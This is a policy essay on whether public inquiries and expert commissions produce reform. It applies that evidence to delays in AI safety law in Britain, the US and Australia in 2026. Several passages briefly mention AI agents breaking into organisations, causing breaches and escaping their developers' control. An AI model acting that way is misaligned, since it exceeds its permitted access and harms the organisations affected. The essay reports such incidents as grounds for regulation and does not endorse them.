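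An inquiry can look like a success or a failure, depending on which recommendation one checks. The inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, proposed reforms to how doctors certify deaths, and the later inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospitals had to repeat the proposal. But Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 57 studies in *What we do and do not know about public inquiries*, credit the Shipman inquiry with changes to cremation rules, doctors' access to drugs and the regular checks on their fitness to practise.

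In 2024 the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee found that governments have no duty to act on an inquiry's recommendations or to explain why they haven't, and that nobody systematically monitors what they do (*Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, 2024). The committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to do this monitoring. An earlier Lords committee had recommended reforms to inquiries in 2014, but successive governments had not made them. The 2024 committee called this "inexcusable", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What’s on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024).

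Ministers replied to the committee's report within five months. They accepted six of its nine recommendations, according to 2 Hare Court (2025), another set of barristers' chambers. The committee's chair, Lord Norton, said they had agreed with "all our principal recommendations" (UK Parliament, *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, 2025). Both accounts could be right if the other three recommendations were minor. Ministers also promised to look at who should be accountable for carrying out inquiries' recommendations (UK Government, *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*, 2025).

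Two months later, in a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament, a peer was asking how and when they would do any of this. That December, the Institute for Government concluded that inquiries were taking longer, costing more and too often failing to bring meaningful change. *Public inquiries: are they fit for purpose?*, by the Warwick law professor Andrew Williams, listed seven reviews of the inquiry system since 2014 and found in July 2026 that none had prompted the government to coordinate reform.

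### American and Canadian commissions

A more systematic study, Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), covers all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama counted a panel as a commission if it was temporary, had only advisory powers, included at least one private citizen and had to deliver its final report within four years. He found that many of the reports had led to important reforms, although commentators often assume that such reports are ignored.

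He measured success in two ways, according to reviews of the book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. The first was whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. For the second, he asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate each commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median commission scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, scored highest at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest at 1.33.

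Tama then found that three features went with more influence: being appointed after a disaster or scandal rather than in quiet times, being created by the executive branch rather than Congress, and having a narrow remit rather than a broad one. The first is the most surprising, because presidents often appoint commissions after a scandal just to relieve the pressure on themselves. A review started for a poor motive can therefore still succeed.

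With only 51 cases, it is hard to separate causes that often occur together. The 9/11 Commission got the highest score even though Congress created it and gave it a broad remit. Tama also accepts in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that national security commissions may not be typical of commissions in general.

The reviewers raised further doubts. Erik Dahl considered Tama's definition of success reasonable but thought it set "the bar rather low". By that definition, a panel on the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa succeeded because it led to more money for embassy security, even though it didn't change how seriously Americans took terrorism. Loch Johnson objected that ratings based on interviews were debatable. He added that researchers can miss quiet administrative changes, which would make commissions look less influential than they were.

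The two-year limit can also miss influence that comes later. President George W. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group, which reported in 2006. Barack Obama adopted them as a senator, and they guided his policy as president from 2009, according to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011).

Tama discusses two earlier researchers who reached very different results. Thomas Wolanin traced 99 commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. Amy Zegart found that the government left the vast majority of intelligence commissions' proposals unimplemented in the decade before September 2001.

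| Researcher | Sample | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Government | 68 British public inquiries, 1990–2017 | Dedicated follow-up by a select committee | 6 of 68 |
| Wolanin | 99 American commissions | Action on at least one important recommendation | About half |
| Tama | 51 American national security commissions, 1981–2006 | Interviewees' ratings of impact, from 1 to 5 | Median of 2.95 |
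| Zegart | American intelligence commissions in the decade before September 2001 | Each proposal that the government implemented | A small minority |

Inwood and Johns, in *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change*, compared ten landmark Canadian inquiries. The Mowat Centre (2016), a Canadian think tank, cites what appears to be the same comparison, in which the effects on policy ranged from "transformative and direct" to "marginal and limited". Ten landmark cases can show how much inquiries differ, but not how often an ordinary one succeeds.

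### Why the rates are hard to read

Wolanin's and Zegart's findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because he counted commissions and she counted proposals. Suppose ten commissions make 20 proposals each, and five of them each get one important proposal adopted. Half of the commissions have succeeded by Wolanin's standard, but the government has carried out only 2.5% of the proposals.

Governments also tend to appoint reviews for difficult problems, since ministers would probably settle easy ones without a review. A low success rate may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems more than any fault in the reviews.

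An accepted recommendation may come to nothing. Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its Medicare review, but several were only for officials to consider something. Even a reform that the government carries out may achieve little. In a review of Tama's book, Glenn Hastedt gives the example of the civil liberties oversight board that followed the 9/11 Commission's report. He called the board "virtually invisible" under two presidents.

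Some reforms would have happened without a review. The Mowat Centre asks whether a commission causes change or its appointment just shows that change was already coming. Australian ministers, for example, were preparing AI laws before the Medicare review began. But Goodwin and colleagues note that by the time a long inquiry ends, people may have dealt with many of the issues by other means or quietly forgotten them.

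These problems bias the rates in different directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. Wolanin's figure of one half is the closest match to the threshold in the invented example, but it probably overstates how often governments impose binding rules, because acting on an important recommendation can mean doing much less than that. Anyone who argues for waiting shouldn't assume that a finding of danger will lead to a binding rule.

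### Do inquiries make people lose interest?

British critics often accuse ministers of using an inquiry to kick an issue "into the long grass", where everyone will forget it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested this in his 2007 paper "Scything the grass". He compared press coverage of 18 events that led to a public inquiry with coverage of 22 that didn't, all between 1984 and 2003. For each event, he counted articles in two national broadsheets over eight weeks, in two-week periods.

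Events that lead to inquiries usually get more coverage at the start, and heavy coverage falls faster. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's early analyses, attention seemed to drop more quickly after an inquiry was announced. When he chose comparison events that had also attracted heavy coverage, the difference was no longer statistically significant. He suggests that observers see a big story fade after a minister appoints an inquiry and mistakenly credit the inquiry.

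With a sample of 40 events, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it doesn't show what happened after eight weeks. Like his 2010 study of when ministers appoint inquiries, it leaves out advisory bodies, so it applies to AI only indirectly. But it weakens the claim that ministers can make the press lose interest just by appointing an inquiry.

Press coverage fell steeply within the first two or three weeks, whether or not there was an inquiry. Australia's seven-week review was very quick by official standards, but even a review that fast will usually report after the heaviest coverage has passed, so something other than press attention has to keep ministers working on the problem.

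### Which features might help?

Most of the evidence on review design comes from individual cases. It can show how a design feature might work, but not how much difference it usually makes.

A deadline should help a review report while people still want reform. Tama thinks executive commissions do better than congressional ones partly because presidents can appoint them faster, which is evidence that speed helps. But the 9/11 Commission succeeded even though it reported almost three years after the attacks. In 2017 the Institute for Government proposed that inquiries publish interim reports within months, according to the New Law Journal. This would let ministers act on urgent findings without rushing the rest of the inquiry.

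Outsiders need to see a recommendation before they can press a government to adopt it, but publishing a report doesn't ensure action. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission led by the governor of Illinois, Otto Kerner. Its report sold more than two million copies, but Tama writes that it produced no significant change in policy. The 9/11 Commission also reached a large public, and its members then lobbied hard for their proposals, even after the commission had formally ended.

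The Lords committee's experience suggests that a duty to respond might produce little more than a polite reply. The response to the Mid Staffordshire inquiry was more useful because it included plans for action. The health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later, and a select committee held its own investigation. Shepheard thinks this should be the norm. But it is hard to know whether these procedures caused the reforms or whether the scandal was so serious that ministers would have acted anyway.

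The best-documented case for making a named person responsible for following up on a review is the Robb-Silberman Commission, which Bush appointed in 2004 after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He mainly wanted to defuse a political problem before an election, so expectations were low. The commission made 74 proposals. Bush ordered the heads of agencies to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, how they would carry out each one. She met with them often to press them on the proposals they resisted.

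Two of the proposals were to reorganise the FBI and the Justice Department. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed the change to his bureau, but both reforms went through within a year. Officials told Tama that these changes would not have happened without the commission. Their accounts are unusually good evidence because some came from the FBI, which had opposed the reform. But Townsend's authority came from the president, and an official without that backing could probably have done little more than ask for updates.

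When no one in government takes responsibility for following up on a review, the reviewers may have to do it themselves. Ian Kennedy, who had chaired an inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol, wrote his own follow-up report because the government had not sponsored one, according to Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*.

Governments can also draft legislation while a review is running, so that a bill is ready when politicians want one. In early 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of terrorist attacks on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Hardly anyone took notice. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. Dahl links this to research on disasters,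 which finds that a crisis is most likely to bring reform if the idea is already on the agenda.

California's SB 53 also fits this pattern, since Scott Wiener's bill was already before the legislature when the expert group reported. But drafts that became law are easier to remember than the many that nobody used.

Interim measures may outlast the emergency that prompted them. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, which didn't prevent a thorough review by the 9/11 Commission, created a year later. Some of the act's new surveillance powers were set to expire at the end of 2005, but after short extensions, Congress made most of them permanent in March 2006.

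The expiry date also forced Congress to return to the subject and pass a bill. This gave supporters of the Robb-Silberman Commission's proposal for a national security division in the Justice Department a bill to attach it to, and the 2006 law that renewed the powers created the division.

Some triggers are stronger and put recommendations into effect unless the legislature rejects them. Members of Congress often wanted the savings from closing military bases but didn't want to lose one in their own district. From 1991 an independent commission drew up a list of closures, which the president and Congress had to accept or reject as a whole. If the president approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted against them within a set time, which it never did. Tama's study excludes these commissions because this power gave them a different kind of influence from that of commissions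 that only advise.

A similar law could make a review's draft rules for frontier AI take effect unless the legislature rejected them by a fixed date. But the legislature would have to agree to this in advance, and politicians who want to avoid a decision have little reason to.

### Can a court force a decision?

American courts can sometimes order a federal agency to stop delaying. The Administrative Procedure Act tells agencies to deal with matters within a reasonable time and lets courts compel action that they have "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 1984 a federal appeals court set out how to judge such delays in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, usually known as the TRAC case. Consumer advocates had complained that the Federal Communications Commission was taking years to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers money. The court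 listed six factors:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- If Congress has set a timetable, or has otherwise indicated how fast it expects the agency to move, this can define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic regulation.
- The court should consider whether speeding up one decision would hold up others that matter as much or more.
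- It should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has no improper motive.

The court didn't set the FCC a deadline for its decisions. It kept the case open and required reports on the agency's progress.

A court considers the factors only if the agency has a duty to act, so the third factor alone cannot help people who want rules on dangerous AI. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires. Congress has not told any agency to license frontier models or test them before release, so a court has no such duty to enforce.

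The Super Intelligence Force would be even harder to sue. It reports to Trump, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. Executive orders also usually state that they give nobody a right to sue. A court is therefore very unlikely to make the Force report if it misses its February deadline.

People can create a more limited duty by petitioning an agency to make a rule under powers it already has. The agency must answer within a reasonable time, and a court can use the TRAC factors to decide whether it has taken too long. But courts give agencies a lot of freedom to refuse. In the case of lead paint hazards, the Environmental Protection Agency had granted a petition for new standards but still hadn't proposed them eight years later. In 2017 a court found that the agency had a legal duty to act and ordered it to propose the standards within 90 days.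 A group asking for AI rules would currently have a much weaker case.

In Britain, too, judges are generally reluctant to overrule a minister who refuses an inquiry, according to Williams, but claimants have had more success where human rights law required the state to investigate a death.

### A congressional commission on AI

On 23 October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the American commerce secretary, proposed that Congress create a bipartisan commission that would make its initial report within six months (Baird, 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*). Its members would include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers.

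The commission would answer four questions. What should the federal government do, and what capabilities does it need? What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them? How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information? Which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent?

Tama's findings suggest the plan has mixed prospects. It would follow a series of alarming incidents, which should help. However, his definition of a crisis covers disasters and government scandals, and the AI breaches of 2026 were mostly companies' failures. The other two conditions count against the plan, because Congress would create the commission and the commission's four questions cover almost all of AI policy. A narrower remit might work better, such as deciding which incidents developers must report and which agency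 should receive the reports.

The proposed membership is a larger risk. In 2010 Obama appointed an 18-member commission on the federal deficit that included 12 sitting members of Congress. Only 11 members backed its final proposals. Tama argues that the sitting members faced the same partisan pressures on the commission as in Congress, and that respected former members would have been better. More than two-thirds of the national security commissions he studied were unanimous, which he considers important to their influence. Baird may want committee leaders because they can turn proposals into bills, but they could do that without sitting on the commission.

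Her precedents don't support a six-month timetable very well. The commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War worked in 1995 and 1996, years after the Soviet Union collapsed. One of its leaders, Harold Brown, told Tama that "we didn't make a big push" for its recommendations. The 9/11 Commission took about 20 months.

A better example of speed is the task force that the Markle Foundation, a private charity, set up in April 2002. Within six months it had a detailed plan for how intelligence agencies should share information. Baird writes that agencies began to follow its recommendations before the 9/11 Commission reported. She ran the foundation, so she isn't a neutral judge of its influence. But the case suggests that a private group could start drafting AI proposals without waiting for Congress to create a commission. Baird wants legislators to be ready by the spring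 of 2027. If Congress set up the commission in February and it took six months, it would report in August.

The Super Intelligence Force already exists and should report sooner than Baird's commission. It has some of the advantages Tama found, because it is an executive body created after a series of incidents. But it lacks the independence and bipartisan membership that he thinks give commissions their political credibility. Trump is also unlikely to press agencies to regulate as Bush pressed them to reorganise. Baird's commission could offer Congress advice that didn't come from the White House, but if its members disagreed, opponents of regulation could cite that as a reason to wait longer.

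Baird argues that Congress should act "right away" on some steps, including requirements for independent reviewers inside the companies and for government safety reviews. The evidence on follow-through supports her, because these protections wouldn't depend on what happened to the commission's report. They would still be hard to pass. A compulsory government safety review is close to what Trump ruled out in June, and a commission can't remove the threat of a veto.

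She doesn't say how long these first requirements should last. If Congress set them to expire a few months after the commission's report was due, it would have to vote on the subject again, as it did when the Patriot Act's powers ran out.

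## How do observers judge these delays, and what do governments reply?

Some people who criticise governments for delaying AI rules would accept a date for a decision, others want a bill, and a few want that bill to outlaw a whole class of systems. A minister's reply can therefore satisfy one critic without addressing another's complaint.

### What have British ministers committed themselves to?

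Nuala Polo leads British policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she points out that in Narayan's October package ministers promised only to consider stronger protections, explore changes to the cyber bill and look at near-miss reporting. She found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents, which she called the most modest measure, might apply only to the operators of essential services that an agent attacks, not to the company that built the agent.

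Later events have supported her reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported the same speech as a firm promise to amend the bill to protect organisations from AI-powered attacks and loss of control. But the amendment that 10 Downing Street announced seven weeks later concerned a review of whether the bill should cover the government's own services.

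Polo's test leaves out work that needs no new commitment. Narayan said in the speech that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known software weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster fixes protect the public without legislation, though they don't affect developers' conduct.

Narayan answered calls for a law in the speech, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Ministers decide what is necessary, so this doesn't commit them to legislating. He also told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, but a company that ignored him would face no penalty.

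His remark that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" came before the October speech and, as Breese reports, concerned superintelligence, so it doesn't answer Polo. The principle is reasonable, since governments do sometimes pass laws mainly to appear active. But ministers could partly answer Polo's complaint without an immediate bill, by setting a date for deciding whether developers must report incidents.

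By 30 November Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI develops, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). This went further than earlier statements that AI was already regulated. But like Narayan's August remark about voluntary testing, it gave no way to tell when the approach was no longer sufficient.

### What do parliamentary committees say the law lacks?

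The most detailed criticism comes from the Commons business committee, which published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The report lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to a summary by SCL, the Society for Computers & Law. The table pairs each with the nearest thing ministers had offered by early December.

| What the committee says is missing | Nearest ministerial answer |
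|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm, and risk thresholds | AISI's draft international standards, due before the G20's Miami meeting |
| A legal power to get access to models | Voluntary access for AISI |
| Independent checks of developers' safety claims | An offer of AISI's help, and a principle for the G20 to adopt |
| Sufficient controls on training, testing, in-house use and containment | The same draft standards, which will be voluntary |
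| Compulsory safety assessments before the release of high-risk systems | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | Possible additions to the cyber bill |
| Powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and release | No new measure apparent |
| Sufficient safeguards for models that nobody can recall | No new measure apparent |
| Adequate rules on liability and redress | No new measure apparent |
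| Sufficient protection for whistleblowers | No new measure apparent |

None of these answers yet binds developers. The committee's hearings help explain why it wants more than voluntary measures. Developers told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but companies use different safety thresholds, and each judges its own systems. Former employees said that commercial pressures, contracts and financial disincentives can keep staff from raising concerns. If they are right, protecting whistleblowers may matter as much as testing, because staff are among the few people who could tell officials that a company was hiding a problem.

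The committee sees potential economic benefits in AI. It used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it argues that safeguards would give smaller firms the confidence to adopt the technology. This argument is plausible, but the £400 billion figure estimates what AI might add, not how much would be lost without safeguards.

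The committee is surprisingly patient. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to open before late 2027, so Britain might not have a law until 2028 even if ministers accepted every recommendation. The committee did warn that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Twelve days later, Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact but no frontier AI bill.

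In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, had asked for a much broader law. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a system with heavier duties for riskier AI, a single oversight body with power to punish companies, and bans on some uses, such as subliminal techniques. High-risk systems might need official approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee also wants better safeguards where AI makes decisions about people. It argues that human sign-off isn't enough if the person lacks the information or independence to question the decision.

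Like Australia's abandoned guardrails, this law would affect many organisations that only use AI, as well as the few companies that build frontier models. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence six days before the report came out. He argued that the protections "cannot wait" until the risks become reality, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

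Supporters of regulation also disagree about who should enforce it. The business committee wants a new regulator separate from AISI, with ministers deciding what risks are acceptable and AISI supplying the evidence. The LabourList article proposed turning AISI into the regulator instead. This would probably be quicker, because AISI already has the experts, but companies might share less with it once it could punish them. A minister could fairly say that Parliament hasn't agreed on which bill to pass, although that is also a reason to hold the consultation that ministers promised in January 2025.

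Ministers appeared to have published no formal response to either report by early December. The British government normally replies to select committees within two months, so its reply to the business committee was not due until January, but a reply to the human rights committee would already be late.

Their general answer in December 2025 was that AI was already regulated and that the existing framework could keep pace with the technology, as City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports. This fairly directly contradicts the human rights committee, which found that existing laws focus on the people who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block a dangerous one.

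The government has at least clearly rejected a "kill switch", a means of turning off an AI model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a September commentary by lawyers. The lawyers argue that a switch would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it. That seems right for a model running in several countries, though a British order could still cut off a service sold in Britain. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login security, asked ministers in October to consider kill switches for the cyber bill anyway. Critics can argue against the reasons for a refusal, which is harder when ministers say they are still thinking.

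### Why campaigners don't trust governments to hurry

Andrea Miotti, the chief executive of ControlAI, criticised Starmer's government in September 2025, saying that "Every delay puts us all at risk", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. His claim is too broad, because a short delay that lets officials repair a badly drafted rule could make people safer. It is more persuasive about this delay, since ministers hadn't even opened the consultation that might have improved the rule.

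Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, has asked for binding global rules with "tripwires" to ensure that developers test highly powerful models and fit them with off switches. If each tripwire were a measurable model ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, the rules would resemble a conditional commitment.

Some critics question the government's motives as well as its speed. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, had understood in late 2024 that an AI safety bill was coming soon. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that her committee later asked the science minister whether American criticism of Europe's approach to AI had delayed the bill. The minister was Patrick Vallance, who now chairs the AI taskforce. He was part of the government that delayed the bill, though this doesn't show that he opposed it.

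Fraser made a similar complaint about the Australian government's record in July 2026, two months before the government disclosed the Medicare breach. Ministers had just announced a list of AI safety "priorities", and he found that most were old. In late 2024, they had committed to a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A promised consultation on privacy law dated from the same year. In July 2023, a royal commission had recommended rules on automated decisions by government, after an unlawful scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

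In November the government announced a regulator that could impose penalties, which answered some of Fraser's criticism. Piper Alderman notes that the new measures matched early advice from a parliamentary committee, so ministers could also say they had listened to Parliament. The committee's final report then agreed with Fraser that the AI Safety Institute needs more money. It also asked for evaluators to be placed inside frontier companies, with "employee-like access" to the companies' systems.

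But the timetable may already have slipped. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reported that, before the November announcement, the government aimed to introduce its legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Albanese then promised the bill for 2027. A delay of a few months would matter little if the bill arrived, but his government has abandoned one set of AI rules before.

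Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the United States must slow AI development while models are near human ability, so that companies have time to test them. He doubts that Congress could override a presidential veto of such a law, but thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, might attract enough Republicans. He also wants people to draft stronger legislation now, because the next serious incident could make politicians far more willing to act. The Homeland Security proposal of 2001, for example, was drafted before the September 11 attacks and gained political support after them.

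His more urgent claim, that disaster is more likely than not without this extra time, rests on his own judgement about whether developers can control superhuman systems. People who disagree could still support incident reporting, which would help them find out whether he was right.

Members of the Trump administration have replied to such warnings in different ways. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the predictions of catastrophe alarmist and said that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Within a week Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, acknowledged serious risks that governments must address, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). A government could give both answers if it left testing to companies and dealt with the consequences itself. Clayton's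 view that existing agencies would handle any wrongdoing fits that approach. But an agency can punish a company only for breaking a law, and no federal law clearly requires developers to report that their agents have escaped.

### The case for waiting, or for lighter rules

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative science secretary in 2023, gave perhaps the best official defence of waiting. A week after that year's AI safety summit, she told MPs that Britain needed to "properly understand the risks" before legislating. The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* reports that she also argued a voluntary agreement on testing could protect people sooner, because a law would take about a year and developers would release the next models within six months.

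Donelan's argument that a voluntary agreement would be faster than a law was a good one at the time. The companies did share models with AISI, and a bill introduced that month could hardly have passed in time to cover the next generation. But ministers could have made the agreement first and prepared a law while it ran. Donelan herself said that Britain would "absolutely" have to legislate eventually. Three years later the voluntary agreement was still in place, although a law would have taken only a year.

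Others thought Britain already worried too much about extreme dangers. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, two think-tank researchers, argued around the time of the summit that Britain's emphasis on existential risk was a "misguided path" that could slow the adoption of useful AI. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* links their view to a 2024 parliamentary report with similar worries. Castro and Omaar wrote before AI agents broke into real organisations, so their view of the dangers is dated, but their concern about lost benefits is still relevant. A Microsoft study that Jackson cites estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cost Britain more than £150 billion.

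Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in a high figure. More importantly, the estimate covers slow adoption across the economy. A rule that held back a few frontier models for a month of testing would cost far less, unless it discouraged companies from launching in Britain at all.

Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed a single AI regulator in a June 2026 debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament. He wants existing regulators to apply shared principles to AI and to balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. Someone who thinks existing regulators are enough can decide now not to create another, so this isn't an argument for waiting. His approach suits AI that advises bank customers or reads medical scans, since those sectors already have regulators, but it suits frontier development less well because no existing British regulator can require a developer to hand over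 an unreleased model.

Some companies want practical security measures without much new law. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, welcomed the October package and its focus on incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Her company may gain when customers spend more on defence, whether or not developers have to be more careful. Still, her position is compatible with a narrow reporting duty, and few of the measures critics want most urgently would be more burdensome than that.

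### Businesses that want certainty

In a parliamentary debate on 8 January 2026 (transcribed by Parallel Parliament), a speaker complained that companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux". The speaker wanted to build on the previous Conservative government's record and was worried about growth, so criticism of the delay doesn't come only from people who fear AI.

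But the need for certainty is a reason to make a decision, whichever way it goes. Businesses could also plan around a ministerial announcement that there would be no frontier AI law before 2030, if they believed it. Uncertainty hasn't made Britain unattractive to everyone. In a Barclays survey that City AM cited in September 2025, 62% of executives saw Britain as a more attractive base than Europe. That result could reflect tax, language or dislike of EU rules, so it doesn't show whether they would have preferred a clear British law.

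OpenAI has gone further and called for compulsory national safety rules, including independent assessments and criteria for slowing or stopping development. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that the company has an interest in such rules, since rich developers can pay for expensive tests more easily than poorer ones. OpenAI also wants the rules to focus on the biggest companies. This weakens the objection, because start-ups would not have to pay for the tests, though they might have to once they grew large enough to compete with OpenAI.

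Ministers can no longer say that the whole industry opposes binding rules. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, so ministers could reasonably ask which rules it would accept, and publishing a draft would be a good way to find out.

### What do the polls show?

Polls in Britain and the United States find large majorities in favour of controls on AI. According to City AM, YouGov found that nearly four in five Britons supported creating an AI regulator. It also found that 96% wanted audits of powerful systems, 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, and 90% wanted developers to need approval before training frontier models. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety.

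Majorities above 90% are rare on any disputed policy, so it is worth checking what the pollsters asked. City AM doesn't reproduce the questions or say whether the figures leave out people who answered "don't know". Almost anyone would agree that somebody should be able to shut down "unsafe" AI, because the word already implies that it should be stopped. Fewer might agree if the question mentioned higher prices or the loss of a service they used.

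In another British survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks. The figure comes from a Romanian news report of June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, so the original English wording may differ slightly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Polo works, also argues for stronger regulation, but the result is close to YouGov's.

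Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. This is better evidence than the British figures because the question apparently mentioned a trade-off. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The 67% is close to the 64% in the September poll that the Associated Press cited. He doesn't name the pollsters.

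None of these results shows support for a particular bill. Someone who wants the government to be able to stop dangerous AI might favour Sobel's ban, a general AI regulator or a short law on testing, or might reject all three after reading the details. People can also support a policy without caring much about it. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the Republicans' losses in November, which would be high for a new issue. But the polls do make it hard for a minister to blame the lack of a bill on public opposition.

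### How do the three reviews compare?

The table applies the six features of a useful review to Britain's AI taskforce, Washington's Super Intelligence Force and Australia's rapid review, as they stood in early December 2026. "Unknown" means the government had not made the answer public or no reliable report of it had appeared.

Britain's taskforce does worst, as expected of a delivery unit. Its lines of authority are also circular, since the Cabinet Office says that Narayan leads the taskforce and that it reports to both the cabinet secretary and Narayan. Australia's review does somewhat better than the other two, mainly because its questions were clear and the public saw its recommendations.

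| Feature | Vallance taskforce (Britain) | Super Intelligence Force (United States) | Rapid review (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No: none published | Partly: 120 days, probably ending on 12 February 2027, but extendable | No: none in its terms, though it took about seven weeks |
| Clear terms of reference | No: a broad remit and no published terms | Partly: a very broad charter with a specific question on incident reporting | Yes: published questions on what companies should report, when and to whom |
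| Independence | No: a minister leads it | No: it reports to the president and his chief of staff | No: the prime minister's department led it |
| Publication | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: the recommendations but not the report |
| Duty to respond | Unknown | Unknown: none reported | Unknown: ministers accepted all 18 recommendations on the day they published them |
| Interim measures | Partly: AISI's voluntary testing continues | Partly: a voluntary warning channel, still in design | Unknown: none reported |
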